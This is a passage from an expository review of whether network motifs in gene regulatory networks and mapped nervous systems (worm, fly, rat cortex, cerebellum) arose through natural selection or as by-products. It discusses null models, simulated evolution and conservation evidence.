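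In *From the connectome to brain function* (2013), Bargmann and Marder argue from such cases that a wiring diagram is necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. They point out that it leaves open the dynamics of individual neurons, the effects of neuromodulators, and the use of parallel pathways. In their view, a connectome contains many potential circuits, and the animal's state and surroundings help determine which are active. They argue against inferring behaviour directly from a connectome, but they do not conclude that mapping connections is useless. Without the map, an experimenter would not know which neurons to record from or silence.

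An intervention on a neural motif supports a causal role in the state in which the experimenter tested the circuit. The result may not hold when the animal is hungry, asleep or exposed to another neuromodulator. Parallel pathways also make negative results hard to interpret. If silencing Y in a feed-forward loop leaves the behaviour unchanged, Y may have no role in the behaviour, or another pathway may have compensated. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter has to silence the other pathway alone and together with Y.

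## Comparative genomics and simulated evolution

The claim that motifs are common because natural selection favoured them is about the past, so experiments on present-day circuits cannot settle it. Biologists test it by comparing the genes of different species, or by letting simulated networks evolve with and without selection for a task.

### Loops with separate origins

When a trait evolves independently more than once, as wings did in birds and bats, that is good evidence that it is useful. Conant and Wagner (2003) looked for this kind of evidence in *Convergent evolution of gene circuits*. If all the feed-forward loops in a genome were copies of one ancestral loop, their X genes would be related to each other, as would their Y genes and their Z genes. Mazurie, Bottani and Vergassola (2005), in *An evolutionary and functional assessment of regulatory network motifs*, summarise the result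 as showing that the copies of a motif probably did not arise by successive duplications of an ancestral pattern. *Graph Theory and Networks in Biology* reports this finding for yeast and *E. coli*, along with the argument that it supports natural selection as the cause of the motifs.

The finding weakens only one narrow rival explanation, that the loops are copies of an ancestral loop. Duplicating a single regulator can create loops where no ancestral loop existed. Konagurthu and Lesk pointed out that connected hubs can also create many loops independently. Separate origins are therefore evidence for selection only if no other process would repeatedly produce the same pattern.

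*ComPlEx* compares gene networks in thale cress, poplar and rice. It counts a motif as conserved if it is highly enriched in the same functional part of the network in all three species. The feed-forward loop was the most conserved motif, at 41%, and the bi-fan was third, at 35%. The feed-forward loop occurred mainly among genes that respond to stimuli, while the bi-fan occurred mainly among genes for shoot and flower development.

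Loops appear where a cell might need to filter signals, which gives some support to the adaptive case. However, the edges come from co-expression, where the activity of two genes rises and falls together. If X drives Y and Y drives Z, then X and Z can be correlated even if X never binds near Z, so a chain can look like a loop. The three plants also share ancestors, so they may have inherited the pattern rather than evolved it independently.

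### Networks selected for a task

Kashtan and Alon (2005) studied how motifs emerge in simulated evolution. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes the usual model in this line of work, a network of logic gates that evolves to compute a Boolean function. A program randomly changes a population of networks and keeps those that come closest to computing that function.

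*Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks* explains the important variation, in which the goal changes repeatedly but always combines the same sub-goals. For example, the goal could alternate between (A XOR B) AND (C XOR D) and (A XOR B) OR (C XOR D), where XOR means that exactly one of the two inputs is on. A network with a separate part for each XOR only has to change how it combines the two results. When goals changed in this way, the networks evolved a module for each sub-goal. Under a constant goal they usually did not, and even networks that started out modular soon gained connections that raised their fitness and reduced their modularity. According to the survey *Higher-Order Networks Representation and Learning* (2024), the networks with a constant goal also had less significant motifs.

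Both groups of networks evolved under selection for a task, so the difference in motifs must come from how the task changed. The difference could also be a by-product of modularity. A module is a patch of dense connections, and edge swaps break it up just as they break up the local clusters in a network wired only by distance. Ruling this out would require random networks that preserve the modules as well as the degrees.

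Burda, Krzywicki and colleagues (2011), in *Motifs emerge from function in model gene regulatory networks*, asked how much motif enrichment to expect if function were its only cause. In their model, each gene's regulatory region has one binding site for each of the network's transcription factors, and the probability that these sites are occupied determines the gene's transcription rate. They required the genes to follow a particular expression pattern, then looked for motifs across the space of networks that could produce it. The required patterns included a circadian rhythm and multiple steady states, as Xiong, Lancaster and colleagues (2019) report in *Feed-forward regulation adaptively evolves via dynamics rather than topology*.

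Motifs did emerge. According to Gorochowski and colleagues, each motif had its own function in simple tasks, but in more complex ones the motifs worked as parts of a larger system, and their roles made sense only in context. This supports a link between function and motif frequency, but it also suggests that a complex network can't be understood one motif at a time. The method also leaves out history. Real evolution starts from an existing genome and may never reach most of the networks that would work.

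### How loops can arise as by-products

The main alternative explanation is that motifs are by-products of something else. Solé and Valverde (2006) raise this possibility in the title of *Are network motifs the spandrels of cellular complexity?* A spandrel is the space between two neighbouring arches, which results from building the arches whether or not anyone wants it. Gould and Lewontin borrowed the word in 1979 for biological traits that arise as side effects. *The evolution of genetic networks by non-adaptive processes* (Lynch, 2007) considers the non-adaptive explanation for gene networks more generally.

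Gene duplication is the clearest mechanism. Suppose a regulator A activates its own gene and ten others:

1. A copying error duplicates A's gene together with its regulatory region. The copy, B, makes the same protein and has the same binding sites, so A and B regulate themselves, each other and all ten targets.
2. A mutation destroys the site in A's regulatory region that both proteins bind. A no longer responds to itself or to B.
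3. A still activates B, and both still activate the ten targets. The network now has ten feed-forward loops, with A as X and B as Y.

All ten loops could have arisen without helping the cell. If A does not regulate itself, duplication produces 45 bi-fans instead. These patterns will appear over-represented in comparison with degree-preserving randomised networks, because the randomisation does not account for B inheriting A's targets.

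Cordero and Hogeweg (2006) argued for such an origin in *Feed-forward loop circuits as a side effect of genome evolution*. Xiong and colleagues accept that duplication enriches for feed-forward loops in general, but note that nobody had shown this for the type with three activating edges. The mechanism above can produce that type from an activator, and it produces a loop with three repressing edges from a repressor that represses itself. It can produce the common type 1 incoherent loop, in which X activates and Y represses, only if one copy later changes from an activator to a repressor or the reverse. So duplication alone does not fully explain the signs of the edges.

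New edges can also appear without any duplication, because binding sites are short. In the model of Xiong and colleagues, a transcription factor recognises a sequence of eight DNA letters and still binds weakly if two of them are wrong. A regulatory region of 150 letters offers 137 positions, each readable in two directions. In random DNA, the expected numbers of sites for one transcription factor are:

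| Mismatches | Probability at one position and direction | Expected sites per region |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000015 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.00037 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.0038 | 1 |

An average gene therefore has about one weak site for any given transcription factor by chance. If X already regulates Y and Z, a chance site for Y's protein next to Z completes a feed-forward loop. Further mutations can strengthen or erase the site, and this constant gain and loss of sites is called binding-site turnover. Selection tends to remove harmful new edges and leave harmless ones, so it influences which edges remain even when none is an adaptation.

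But turnover explains the existence of loops better than their over-representation. If new binding sites arose independently across the genome, they would create no more loops than a random network with the same degrees contains. An excess requires something that correlates the edges, such as duplication or related regulators that recognise similar sequences.

A useful property can be a by-product. Nagata and Kikuchi (2020), in *Emergence of cooperative bistability and robustness of gene regulatory networks*, sampled toy gene networks at every level of fitness instead of simulating their evolution. They defined fitness as the difference between an output gene's activity with the input on and with it off. The fittest networks had two stable states, which also made them resistant to noise, although noise resistance was not part of the fitness measure. Anyone who saw only the finished networks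 might easily conclude that selection had favoured noise resistance.

### Conservation in yeast

If motifs matter more than other patterns, selection might preserve them better. Mazurie and colleagues tested this in a yeast network of 476 genes, with 905 regulatory edges and 221 interactions between proteins. They checked whether the three genes in each pattern also occurred in four related yeasts. A pattern scored 0 for each yeast that had all three genes or none, and 1 for each that had only one or two. The total, from 0 to 4, is the pattern's "fragility", and a low score suggests that the genes were kept or lost together during evolution.

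The network had 9,962 connected three-gene patterns, including 481 copies of motifs. The motifs' fragility scores did not differ significantly from those of the patterns overall (p = 0.348), whereas randomly chosen genes had clearly different scores. Interacting genes tend to stay together, but those in over-represented patterns showed no stronger tendency to do so than other interacting genes.

This counts against strong claims of selection for motifs as a class, though the test is fairly crude. It tracks only genes, so a loop that lost all its connections in another species would still score 0 if its genes survived. It also pools feed-forward loops with other motifs, including some that involve protein interactions. The 481 copies are not independent, since almost all share genes or edges with others.

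Conservation is also a poor guide to recent adaptation, because a new adaptation can be important to one species and absent from its relatives. Meshi, Shlomi and Ruppin (2007), in *Evolutionary conservation and over-representation of functionally enriched network patterns*, found that the yeast patterns most associated with particular functions consisted mainly of recently evolved genes. *An approach to evaluate the topological significance of motifs and other patterns* reports that the more over-represented patterns were not generally more important for holding the network together.

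Mazurie and colleagues also examined five well-studied yeast pathways. Their best example of loops arising as a by-product is the system that protects yeast from toxic substances. Two related regulators, PDR1 and PDR3, form eight feed-forward loops with their shared targets. But PDR1 controls PDR3 only weakly, the two respond to different signals, and there was no evidence that they cooperate at their targets, so the cell doesn't seem to use the loops as filters. Mazurie and colleagues suggest that the two genes diverged from a common ancestor and that the loops are an unused result of that divergence.

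In the pathway that lets yeast use poor sources of nitrogen, they found motifs among regulators including GAT1 and DAL80, and concluded that the accepted account of the pathway did not need these motifs. *An incoherent feedforward loop facilitates adaptive tuning of gene expression* (Hong, Brandt and colleagues, 2018) complicates that conclusion. Yeast grown for many generations with very little ammonium repeatedly acquired mutations that weakened GAT1's binding to DNA. These mutations made MEP2, the gene for an ammonium transporter, more active, even though GAT1 activates MEP2. GAT1 and the repressor DAL80 control MEP2 through a type 1 incoherent loop, in which a weaker GAT1 also means less repression by DAL80, and this can outweigh the lost activation.

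Hong and colleagues observed selection directly, which cannot be done by comparing genomes. But the loop already existed, and selection adjusted the strength of its edges. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an incoherent loop can affect adaptation, but not that selection assembled it. The result also doesn't contradict Mazurie and colleagues outright, because the motifs in their earlier analysis of this pathway were two-gene patterns.

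### Different circuits for the same task

If a task had only one good solution, simulated evolution should repeatedly produce the same motif. In *Do motifs reflect evolved function?—no convergent evolution of genetic regulatory network subgraph topologies*, Knabe, Nehaniv and Schilstra (2008) evolved networks to turn a periodic pulse into a smooth wave, and the networks did not converge on the same small patterns. François and Hakim (2004) used simulated evolution to design gene circuits for specified functions, and Mazurie and colleagues cite their work as evidence that very different circuits can perform the same task.

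Xiong and colleagues think Knabe's result may be partly explained by the method used. Unlike Burda's and Xiong's groups, Knabe's group did not focus on the most successful runs, and including unsuccessful runs could hide a motif that only successful networks need. Knabe's group had suggested that a fitness penalty for gene expression might remove unnecessary edges and make motifs easier to detect, but when Xiong and colleagues removed this penalty from their own model, feed-forward loops still evolved under selection for filtering.

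The result also depends on which interactions the simulation allows. Warmflash, François and Siggia (2012) allowed interactions between proteins as well as gene regulation, and selected for a delayed start and a fast stop. Feed-forward loops did not evolve, and two alternatives did better even when the researchers imposed a loop and let only its parameters evolve. Xiong and colleagues answer that one alternative was essentially a feed-forward loop whose middle gene also activated itself. In the other, the signal blocked a repressor that the cell otherwise made all the time, and the model included no fitness penalty for making it.

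### Selection with suitable controls

In the most informative design, Xiong and colleagues simulated evolution both with and without selection for the motif's supposed function. Each genome starts with three activator genes, three repressor genes and an effector gene, whose protein largely determines fitness. Genes switch on and off partly at random, at rates taken mostly from yeast. Mutations change the binding sites and rates, and duplicate or delete genes.

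The effector is beneficial in one environment, where the signal stays on, and harmful in the other, where the signal lasts only ten minutes. A good network therefore responds to the lasting signal and ignores the brief one. A mutant replaces the current network if its estimated fitness is higher. Because the estimate comes from a limited number of noisy runs, a slightly worse mutant sometimes replaces a better network, much as happens by chance in a real population. Each simulation continues for 50,000 replacements.

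In the simplest version, the signal can act directly on the effector gene. Some runs reached high fitness, and these often had a coherent feed-forward loop with an AND gate. Runs with low fitness rarely did. Xiong and colleagues then made comparisons to test other explanations:

| Comparison | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|
| Accept every mutation | Mutation alone produces the loop |
| Select for a response to a lasting signal, without any brief signals | Any selection for responding produces the loop |
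| Include brief signals but make responding to them harmless | Brief signals produce the loop even if responding costs almost nothing |
| Add a binding site that breaks the AND gate in an evolved network | The loop is there but does nothing useful |

Loops with AND gates evolved much less often under all three alternative conditions. When Xiong and colleagues broke the gate, the networks responded slightly better to lasting signals but lost more fitness by responding to brief ones. Comparisons like these are needed to argue for selection, and they would work just as well for an artificial network, where training takes the place of selection.

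Other kinds of feed-forward loops did appear without selection for filtering. They usually lacked an AND gate, and excluding binding sites with two mismatches removed most of them. An ordinary motif search would count these loops together with the adaptive ones.

In a second version, the signal could act only on transcription factors, which then controlled the effector. The most successful networks again had feed-forward loops with AND gates, but another pattern, which Xiong and colleagues call a diamond, appeared at every level of fitness. This is the bi-parallel pattern, in which the signal activates two transcription factors and the effector needs both. The two paths are equally long, so the difference in timing must come from the proteins. If one transcription factor has a half-life of 5 minutes and the other 30, and each must reach half its final level to act, the effector starts 30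 minutes after the signal begins but stops 5 minutes after it ends. A feed-forward loop produces the same asymmetry through its wiring.

When Xiong and colleagues removed the brief signals, isolated feed-forward loops with AND gates no longer evolved, but diamonds did, and more often than before. The only noise left was internal, from transcription factors that the cell sometimes makes by accident while the signal is off. A diamond may cope better with this noise because its two transcription factors appear independently. If each is present by accident 5% of the time, both are present only 0.25% of the time. In a feed-forward loop, one can switch on the other, so both are more likely to be present at once. Diamonds also delay the response less, which may be an advantage because most internal bursts are short. Breaking the AND gate reduced fitness here too, so the diamonds were contributing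 to fitness.

The diamond is not over-represented in the gene networks of bacteria or yeast. This does not show that cells rarely use it, because a transcription graph may omit the node for the external signal, which turns a diamond into a fan-in. The feed-forward loops that evolved in the same simulations would still be visible in such a graph.

All this is good evidence that selection for filtering can produce feed-forward loops with AND gates, given realistic mutations, but weaker evidence about how those loops evolved in *E. coli*. Xiong and colleagues scored whether small networks contained the motif, rather than whether large networks had more copies than their randomised versions. They also made AND gates easy to evolve by requiring at least two activators to bind the effector gene.

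Xiong and colleagues meant to select only for a delayed response in their simulation, but the evolved networks still made some effector during brief signals, so they also benefited from stopping production quickly. If researchers can accidentally select for an extra property in a simulation they designed, it will be difficult to tell which property selection favoured in a bacterial loop that evolved long ago.

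### Explaining the frequencies afterwards

Another approach is to start from the known frequencies of the eight signed loops and look for a property that matches them. Widder, Solé and Macía (2012), in *Evolvability of feed-forward loop architecture biases its abundance in transcription networks*, calculated how likely each type is to perform each possible function. The resulting distributions are more sharply peaked for some types than for others, and this peakedness correlated well with how common the types are in nature.

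Nandi and colleagues propose a different property in their 2026 paper. They start from the mutual information between the levels of X and Z:

I(X;Z) = ½ log₂(variance of Z / variance of Z that remains once X is known)

They then compare the loop with a reference circuit in which two independent but statistically identical inputs drive the direct and indirect paths. The difference in information between the two circuits is called the interference information. Under the conditions they consider, it is positive for coherent loops, whose paths reinforce each other, and negative for incoherent ones.

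Within each class, the size of the interference information closely followed the order of abundance in *E. coli* for one set of parameters, in which each gene's protein turned over ten times as fast as that of the gene before it. Total information and the information from the separate paths did not follow this order. Nandi and colleagues could not reproduce yeast's different order by adjusting parameters by hand, so they ran an automated search that rewarded strong interference and penalised departures from the observed abundance ratios.

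The search used the order observed in yeast as its target, so the match is not a prediction. It does show that interference can follow this order with plausible parameters. This isn't trivial, since all four loops in a class had to share the same turnover rates, thresholds and protein numbers, and neither total nor path information consistently reached the targets under the same procedure. But the search cannot show that real yeast genes have these parameters, or that interference made loops common.

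Nandi and colleagues say that even the parameters that make the model match *E. coli* may not describe natural circuits, and that they have not ruled out mutational bias, evolutionary history or selection for dynamic functions. The abundances come from old network maps, and newer maps change the balance between coherent and incoherent loops in *E. coli* and add over-represented types in yeast. The researchers therefore claim only that the type 1 loops dominate their classes, not that the model fits exact frequencies.

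That weaker claim is easier to match by luck. A measure that ranked the loops at random would put the right type first in both classes one time in 16, and at least one of three independent random measures would do so about 18% of the time. The ranking of the top coherent type may also be explained without information theory. If 60% of edges activate and signs are assigned at random, the coherent loop with three activating edges should make up 21.6% of all loops, and each of the other coherent types 9.6%. This would explain why that type ranks first among coherent loops, but not why it is over-represented even after allowing for the ratio of activators to repressors, as Xiong and colleagues state.

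The correlation is also hard to use as an argument for selection, because the most common type of coherent loop gains the most information from interference, while the most common type of incoherent loop loses the most. If selection favoured information about X, it should have favoured the incoherent loops that lose least. Nandi and colleagues suggest that the opposing paths may provide compensation, but they do not connect this to fitness. Strong interference also made the loops more sensitive to changes in their parameters, which could be a disadvantage.

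They propose building the different loop types with matched expression levels and timescales, and measuring whether the type 1 loops have the strongest interference. This would test their account of the circuits, but not of how the circuits evolved. To test the evolutionary claim, one would first measure the parameters of natural loops, then calculate the interference without looking at the abundances, and then predict which types are common in a species not used in the search.

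## Motifs in mapped nervous systems

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* was the first animal whose wiring biologists mapped neuron by neuron. An adult hermaphrodite has 302 neurons, and researchers can identify the same ones in every worm. The 2002 count showed only a modest excess of feed-forward loops. Ordinary anatomy might explain this excess, because about two thirds of the worm's neurons have a left-right partner, signals run mainly from sensory neurons through interneurons to motor neurons, and two neurons can form a synapse only where they touch.

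### Symmetry, layers and contact

*Search for computational modules in the C. elegans brain* (Reigl, Alon and Chklovskii, 2004) examined all three explanations in the nerve ring, a dense bundle of nerve fibres in the worm's head. The study used maps of two animals and repeated the counts with thresholds from one to seven synapses per connection. For three-node patterns, its random networks kept each neuron's number of one-way and reciprocal connections, so a general surplus of reciprocal pairs could not produce spurious motifs. The feed-forward loop was among the most consistently over-represented patterns, as were two symmetric patterns that the 2002 study had missed because they were rare at its threshold of five synapses. Reciprocal pairs were also more common than in random networks with the same degrees.

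Left-right symmetry could favour reciprocal pairs between the left and right copies of a neuron, because a connection between them must run both ways if the two sides mirror each other. Such pairs made up only 7.1% of the reciprocal pairs in one animal and 5.5% in the other. Symmetry also means that a loop on the left can have a twin on the right, so the worm probably has fewer independent loops than the total count. Edge swaps break up these twins, and none of these tests allows for that.

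Layering could favour feed-forward loops, since a loop with a sensory neuron as X, an interneuron as Y and a motor neuron as Z follows the main direction of flow. Reigl and colleagues found that about 40% of the loops do not fit this pattern, either because all three neurons belong to the same group or because a connection runs backwards. They took this as evidence that layering is not a sufficient explanation, but the percentage alone does not show that. The excess in the 2002 count was 35 of 125 loops, or 28%, and these could all be among the 60% that fit the layers. Their stronger argument is that the loop is also over-represented among interneurons alone, which a division into sensory neurons, interneurons and motor neurons cannot explain. A more direct test would be to rewire the network while keeping the number of connections between each pair of groups the same.

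Physical contact between neurons is harder to rule out as an explanation. If X and Y both connect to Z, both touch Z, so they are likely to touch each other and may connect for that reason. Cell-body positions matter little here, because worm neurons have long fibres that meet far from the cell bodies. Reigl and colleagues point out that contact should favour every pattern in which all three pairs connect, including the three-node cycle, yet the cycle is not over-represented. Contact may therefore explain why all three pairs connect, but not why the connections form feed-forward loops.

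In *Random distance dependent attachment as a model for neural network generation in the Caenorhabditis elegans*, Itzhack and Louzoun (2010) proposed a model in which neurons connect with a probability that depends on distance, and a further rule suppresses short cycles. They reported that these two rules can explain the structure of the worm's network. Plasticity could suppress short cycles if a synapse grows stronger when its source fires just before its target, because at least one synapse in a cycle must have the wrong firing order. However, that kind of plasticity comes from research on spiking neurons, and worm neurons do not fire classical action potentials. The model makes it plausible that loops are a by-product of local wiring, but it assumes that short cycles are suppressed.

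Varshney, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network*, repeated the motif search on a corrected and more complete map of 279 neurons. Their null model for triplets fixed the number of one-way and reciprocal connections of each neuron, as the 2004 model did, so it was no stricter. Reciprocal pairs and fully connected triplets were again over-represented. They argue that the motifs may have a functional role because there is "no evidence that proximity is a limiting factor for connectivity".

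Worm neurons can form synapses only with neurons they touch, though each connects to only a fraction of those. They also communicate through gap junctions, channels that pass electrical current directly from cell to cell. Pairs with a gap junction are more likely than other pairs to have a chemical synapse as well. But in a 1987 analysis that Varshney and colleagues cite, Richard Durbin found that the two kinds of connection are essentially independent among neurons that touch. Tests for three-node motifs should also control for contact, by rewiring synapses only between neurons that touch.

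### Patterns with neuron types

Two feed-forward loops can have the same wiring but very different positions in the nervous system. In *Colored Motifs Reveal Computational Building Blocks in the C. elegans Brain*, Qian, Hintze and Adami (2011) therefore labelled every neuron as a sensory neuron, interneuron or motor neuron. With three labels, and with gap junctions treated as two-way edges, the 13 three-node patterns become 273. Their null model keeps the wiring fixed and shuffles the labels, so it tests whether a neuron's type is related to its position in the network.

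Forty of the 273 patterns were significantly over-represented. The chain from a sensory neuron to an interneuron to a motor neuron ranked first, followed by a chain from two interneurons to a motor neuron and a feed-forward loop of only interneurons. Interneurons make up 29% of the network but filled 69% of the positions in the 40 patterns. None of the 40 was a three-node cycle.

The top result reflects how pairs of neuron types connect. If sensory neurons tend to connect to interneurons, and interneurons to motor neurons, the chain will be common without any preference for the chain itself. Qian and colleagues found that the number of connections between each pair of types already differed from chance, but they did not hold those numbers fixed when they tested triplets. The best-connected neurons in the worm are also interneurons. Shuffling the labels gives those neurons random types, which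 makes patterns with many interneurons rarer in the shuffled networks.

Qian and colleagues' four-node results illustrate the limits of correcting for many tests. Like Reigl's group, they compared each pattern's p-value with the smallest p-value that any pattern reached in each random network. In 100,000 shuffles, 505 patterns never occurred as often as in the worm. Yet the corrected p-value for these patterns was 0.0556, because in 5,560 of the shuffles at least one pattern reached a count that no other shuffle matched. They treated all 505 as significant because more shuffles would lower the value. The arithmetic is reasonable, but the patterns overlap so much that they are far from 505 separate discoveries.

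A more recent analysis, *CeDNe* (2025), measured how well each three-node pattern aligns with the direction from sensory to motor neurons, and the feed-forward loop aligned best. This fits the 60% of loops that follow the layers. But some alignment is likely in any network with a main direction of flow, because the edges of a feed-forward loop put its three neurons in a consistent order, while those of a cycle do not. The same analysis reports that every three-node pattern it tested differed significantly from 50 edge-swapped networks, so this test does little to identify which patterns are important.

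### Excitation and inhibition

Until recently, motif searches in the worm left out whether each synapse excites or inhibits its target. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) added predicted signs to a map of 297 neurons and 3,638 connections. They used gene activity to predict each sign from the neurotransmitter the source neuron releases and the receptors for it that the target neuron makes. If the target makes both excitatory and inhibitory receptors, the sign matches the more numerous kind. This gave 1,555 excitatory and 553 inhibitory connections, and left 1,530 unknown. With three possible labels per connection, there are 710 types of three-node pattern.

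All their random networks have exactly the same wiring as the worm. Each one therefore contains the same number of unsigned feed-forward loops, and the study cannot show that such loops are over-represented. It tests whether the signs are independent of the wiring. The main null model shuffles neurotransmitters among the neurons, leaves the receptors in place and works out the signs again. An alternative shuffles the labels directly among the edges. These are the numbers of significant types:

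| What the null model shuffles | Induced: over / under | Partial: over / under |
|---|---|---|
| Neurotransmitters among neurons | 38 / 9 | 49 / 8 |
| Signs among edges | 147 / 148 | 179 / 194 |

The paper's abstract reports 56 over-represented types and 1 under-represented type. The total of 57 matches the partial count under the main null model, but the results section gives 49 and 8, respectively.

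The study's results depend heavily on the choice of shuffle. A neuron that releases an inhibitory transmitter tends to inhibit many of its targets, so edges that share a source tend to share a sign. Shuffling the edges one at a time destroys this correlation, and more than half of the 710 subgraph types then look significant. Most of those results probably reflect the transmitters that individual neurons release rather than the structure of three-neuron circuits.

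The main null model avoids that problem, but its shuffling often pairs transmitters with neurons that lack a matching receptor. The random networks therefore have more unknown edges than the real network and, on average, fewer excitatory ones. That alone would make fully signed types look over-represented and types with unknown edges look under-represented. The results are consistent with this bias. Of the 49 over-represented partial types, 36 had no unknown edge, while all 8 under-represented ones had at least one.

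Agreement between the two null models is reassuring because the edge shuffle keeps the number of edges of each sign fixed. Szilagyi and colleagues report that 33 of the 36 over-represented fully signed partial types were also over-represented under the edge shuffle. Of the other three, two were significantly under-represented and one was not significant.

Three of the eight signed feed-forward loops were over-represented under the main null model, along with two kinds of three-node cycle:

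| Pattern | Z |
|---|---|
| Coherent loop, all three edges excitatory | 3.09 |
| Incoherent loop: X excites Y, Y inhibits Z, X excites Z | 4.18 |
| Incoherent loop: X inhibits Y, Y excites Z, X excites Z | 3.09 |
| Cycle with one inhibitory edge (negative feedback) | 5.14 |
| Cycle with two inhibitory edges (disinhibitory feedback) | 4.54 |

The result for cycles is consistent with earlier studies that found no excess of cycles in the worm, because the signs of the cycles can be unusual even when their total number is ordinary.

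Because the signs are predictions, Szilagyi and colleagues also changed 10% of them at random and checked whether the counts fell. Most of the over-represented types did not become significantly rarer (29 of the 36 fully signed partial ones), but the all-excitatory loop did. They therefore advise against treating this loop as a core feature of the worm's wiring.

The advice is sensible, but this test is biased against the all-excitatory loop. About 74% of the connections with known signs are excitatory. If errors flip 10% of the signs, the excitatory share falls to about 69%, and the expected number of all-excitatory loops falls by 18%, even if the signs were originally independent. A loop with one inhibitory edge should become about 3% more common. A fairer test would compare each altered network with its own shuffled versions. The excess of the all-excitatory loop is still unconfirmed,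 though not refuted. The evidence for the incoherent loops is somewhat better.

### The fruit fly

There are two large maps of the adult fruit fly brain. The hemibrain covers much of the central brain and was presented by Scheffer, Xu and colleagues (2020) in *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain*. FlyWire covers the whole brain. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2024) analysed 127,978 of FlyWire's neurons and about 2.6 million connections of at least five synapses in *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila*.

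The same synapse threshold is stricter in FlyWire than in the hemibrain. The microscope slices are about 8 nanometres thick in the hemibrain and 40 in FlyWire, so a typical synapse appears in 25–60 slices in the hemibrain but only 5–12 in FlyWire. As a result, the software detects fewer synapses per connection in FlyWire. *Convergence-divergence circuits for multimodal integration of innate and learned opponent valences*, a 2026 study of circuits for innate and learned responses, therefore used a threshold of five synapses in the hemibrain and two in FlyWire. Such differences could distort a comparison of raw counts between the maps, although Lin and colleagues found that their measures of reciprocity and clustering changed little with the threshold.

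In the whole fly brain, 13.8% of connections are reciprocated by one in the opposite direction. That is more than 850 times the share expected if connections were random, which would equal the overall connection probability of 0.016%. Reciprocity was also higher than in random networks with the same degrees. An earlier analysis of the hemibrain had also found a surplus of reciprocal connections.

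Lin and colleagues then tested distance, using one connection probability for nearby neurons and another for distant ones. Over 71% of connections join neurons within 50 micrometres of each other, although fewer than 3% of neuron pairs are that close. From these figures, the expected reciprocity is roughly 0.3%, well above the random value but far below the observed 13.8%. Reciprocal connections are therefore still over-represented after controlling for distance in this way. But many neurons within 50 micrometres of each other never touch, so a null model that allowed connections only between touching neurons would be much stricter. Lin and colleagues report the distance test for reciprocity and clustering, not for individual three-node patterns.

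Feed-forward loops and three-node cycles were both over-represented in the whole fly brain compared with random networks with the same degrees. When the group compared each of the brain's 78 regions with its own random networks, feed-forward loops were still over-represented in most regions, but cycles were under-represented in most. The exceptions for feed-forward loops included the mushroom bodies, which the fly uses for learning, and several parts of the central complex, which tracks its heading. The excess of cycles in the whole brain may therefore come largely from the brain's division into regions, which whole-brain rewiring destroys.

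The fly's map also includes a predicted neurotransmitter for each neuron. The most common feed-forward loop consists of three neurons that release acetylcholine, which is excitatory in the fly. Lin and colleagues note that the mix of transmitters is closer to chance in feed-forward loops than in cycles, which contain more inhibitory neurons. The all-excitatory loop may be common mainly because excitatory neurons are common.

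### What compression finds

Bénichou and colleagues ran the broadest test so far, applying their method to 24 whole or partial connectomes from four species. The method includes a motif only if doing so shortens the description of the whole network. In the table below, which shows a selection of the results, the middle column gives the bits saved relative to listing every edge separately, and the last column gives the part of that saving that only motifs provide.

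| Connectome | Total saving (bits) | Saving from motifs |
|---|---|---|
| Worm, head ganglia (two adult maps) | 1,428 and 1,562 | None |
| Worm, hermaphrodite nervous system | 2,167 | 286 (13%) |
| Fly larva, left antennal lobe | 1,550 | None |
| Fly larva, both antennal lobes | 4,117 | 105 (2.6%) |
| Fly larva, whole brain | 149,521 | 28,793 (19%) |
| Adult fly, right antennal lobe | 76,007 | 61 (0.08%) |
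| Adult fly, right mushroom body | 429,773 | 13,657 (3.2%) |
| Sea squirt larva, whole brain | 3,805 | 263 (6.9%) |
| Ragworm larva, whole brain | 15,733 | 325 (2.1%) |

Every whole nervous system contained motifs, but degrees and reciprocity accounted for most of the compression. The result for the worm's head seems to contradict the 2004 study. Both analyses allowed for degrees and reciprocal pairs in roughly the same part of the animal, but only the 2004 study found motifs. Both results can be right, because a pattern that occurs 1.4 times as often as expected can be statistically significant and still save fewer bits than are needed to describe it, especially when copies are not allowed to share neurons. The worm's feed-forward loops would then be a real but slight departure from chance, rather than building blocks that account for much of the wiring.

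The motifs that did help were mostly dense. The most common were groups of three or five neurons in which every neuron connects to every other in both directions, and each pattern appeared in about half of the connectomes. The motifs had no more cycles than their density would predict. Such groups could well be computational units, but dense patches of local wiring would also produce them, and the method has no null model that accounts for distance.

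The fly larva's antennal lobes, its first processing centres for smell, add to this doubt. Motifs appear when the two lobes are analysed together but not when either is analysed alone, possibly because the combined map contains two groups of neurons that connect mainly within their own side. None of the available null models can describe such a division, so motifs may be the most compact substitute.

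### Cortex and cerebellum

Mammalian brains are too large for a complete map of this kind, so the evidence comes from small samples. Song, Sjöström and colleagues recorded from up to four neurons at a time in slices of rat visual cortex (*Highly nonrandom features of synaptic connectivity in local cortical circuits*, 2005). Reciprocal pairs and several closely connected three-neuron patterns were more common than expected. Varshney and colleagues noticed the similarity to the worm's nervous system and suggested that it may reflect shared functional constraints.

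*The impact of neuron morphology on cortical network architecture* (Udvary, Harth and colleagues, 2022) offers another explanation. The team modelled rat cortex from the reconstructed shapes of its neurons and predicted connections from where the branches of different cells overlap. The model contained no preference for any motif, yet it predicted the non-random patterns that experimenters had observed. Neurons of similar shape in the same place meet many of the same partners, which produces clusters. The argument is the same as for the toy network of nodes on a grid, but it is more convincing because it uses real anatomy instead of an invented rule.

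In the model, shape and cell type are enough to produce such motifs, but other factors may also contribute to them in a living cortex. The motifs may still be useful, and selection may have favoured the shapes partly because of the circuits they produce. However, the model weakens the case that similar motifs in worm and cortex serve a similar function, since overlapping branches could produce closed patterns in both.

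*The Cerebellar Connectome* (2026) compared counts of three-node patterns in the cerebellum with those in 1,000 rewired networks. It reports strong deviations for several patterns, but some of the numbers cannot be right. For the pattern with the largest reported excess, it gives a count of 27,297, a random mean of 4,972,225 and a Z-score of +94.64. A count below the mean must have a negative Z-score, so this result needs correction before anyone relies on it.

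### Fan-in and fan-out

Reigl and colleagues found that open patterns, those with an unconnected pair of neurons, were often under-represented in the worm. In the fly, Lin and colleagues report the same for three simple feed-forward patterns, apparently the open fan-in, fan-out and chain. *The Cerebellar Connectome* describes three similar patterns as reflecting "baseline connectivity", but it gives one of them a Z-score of −51.61, which indicates strong under-representation.

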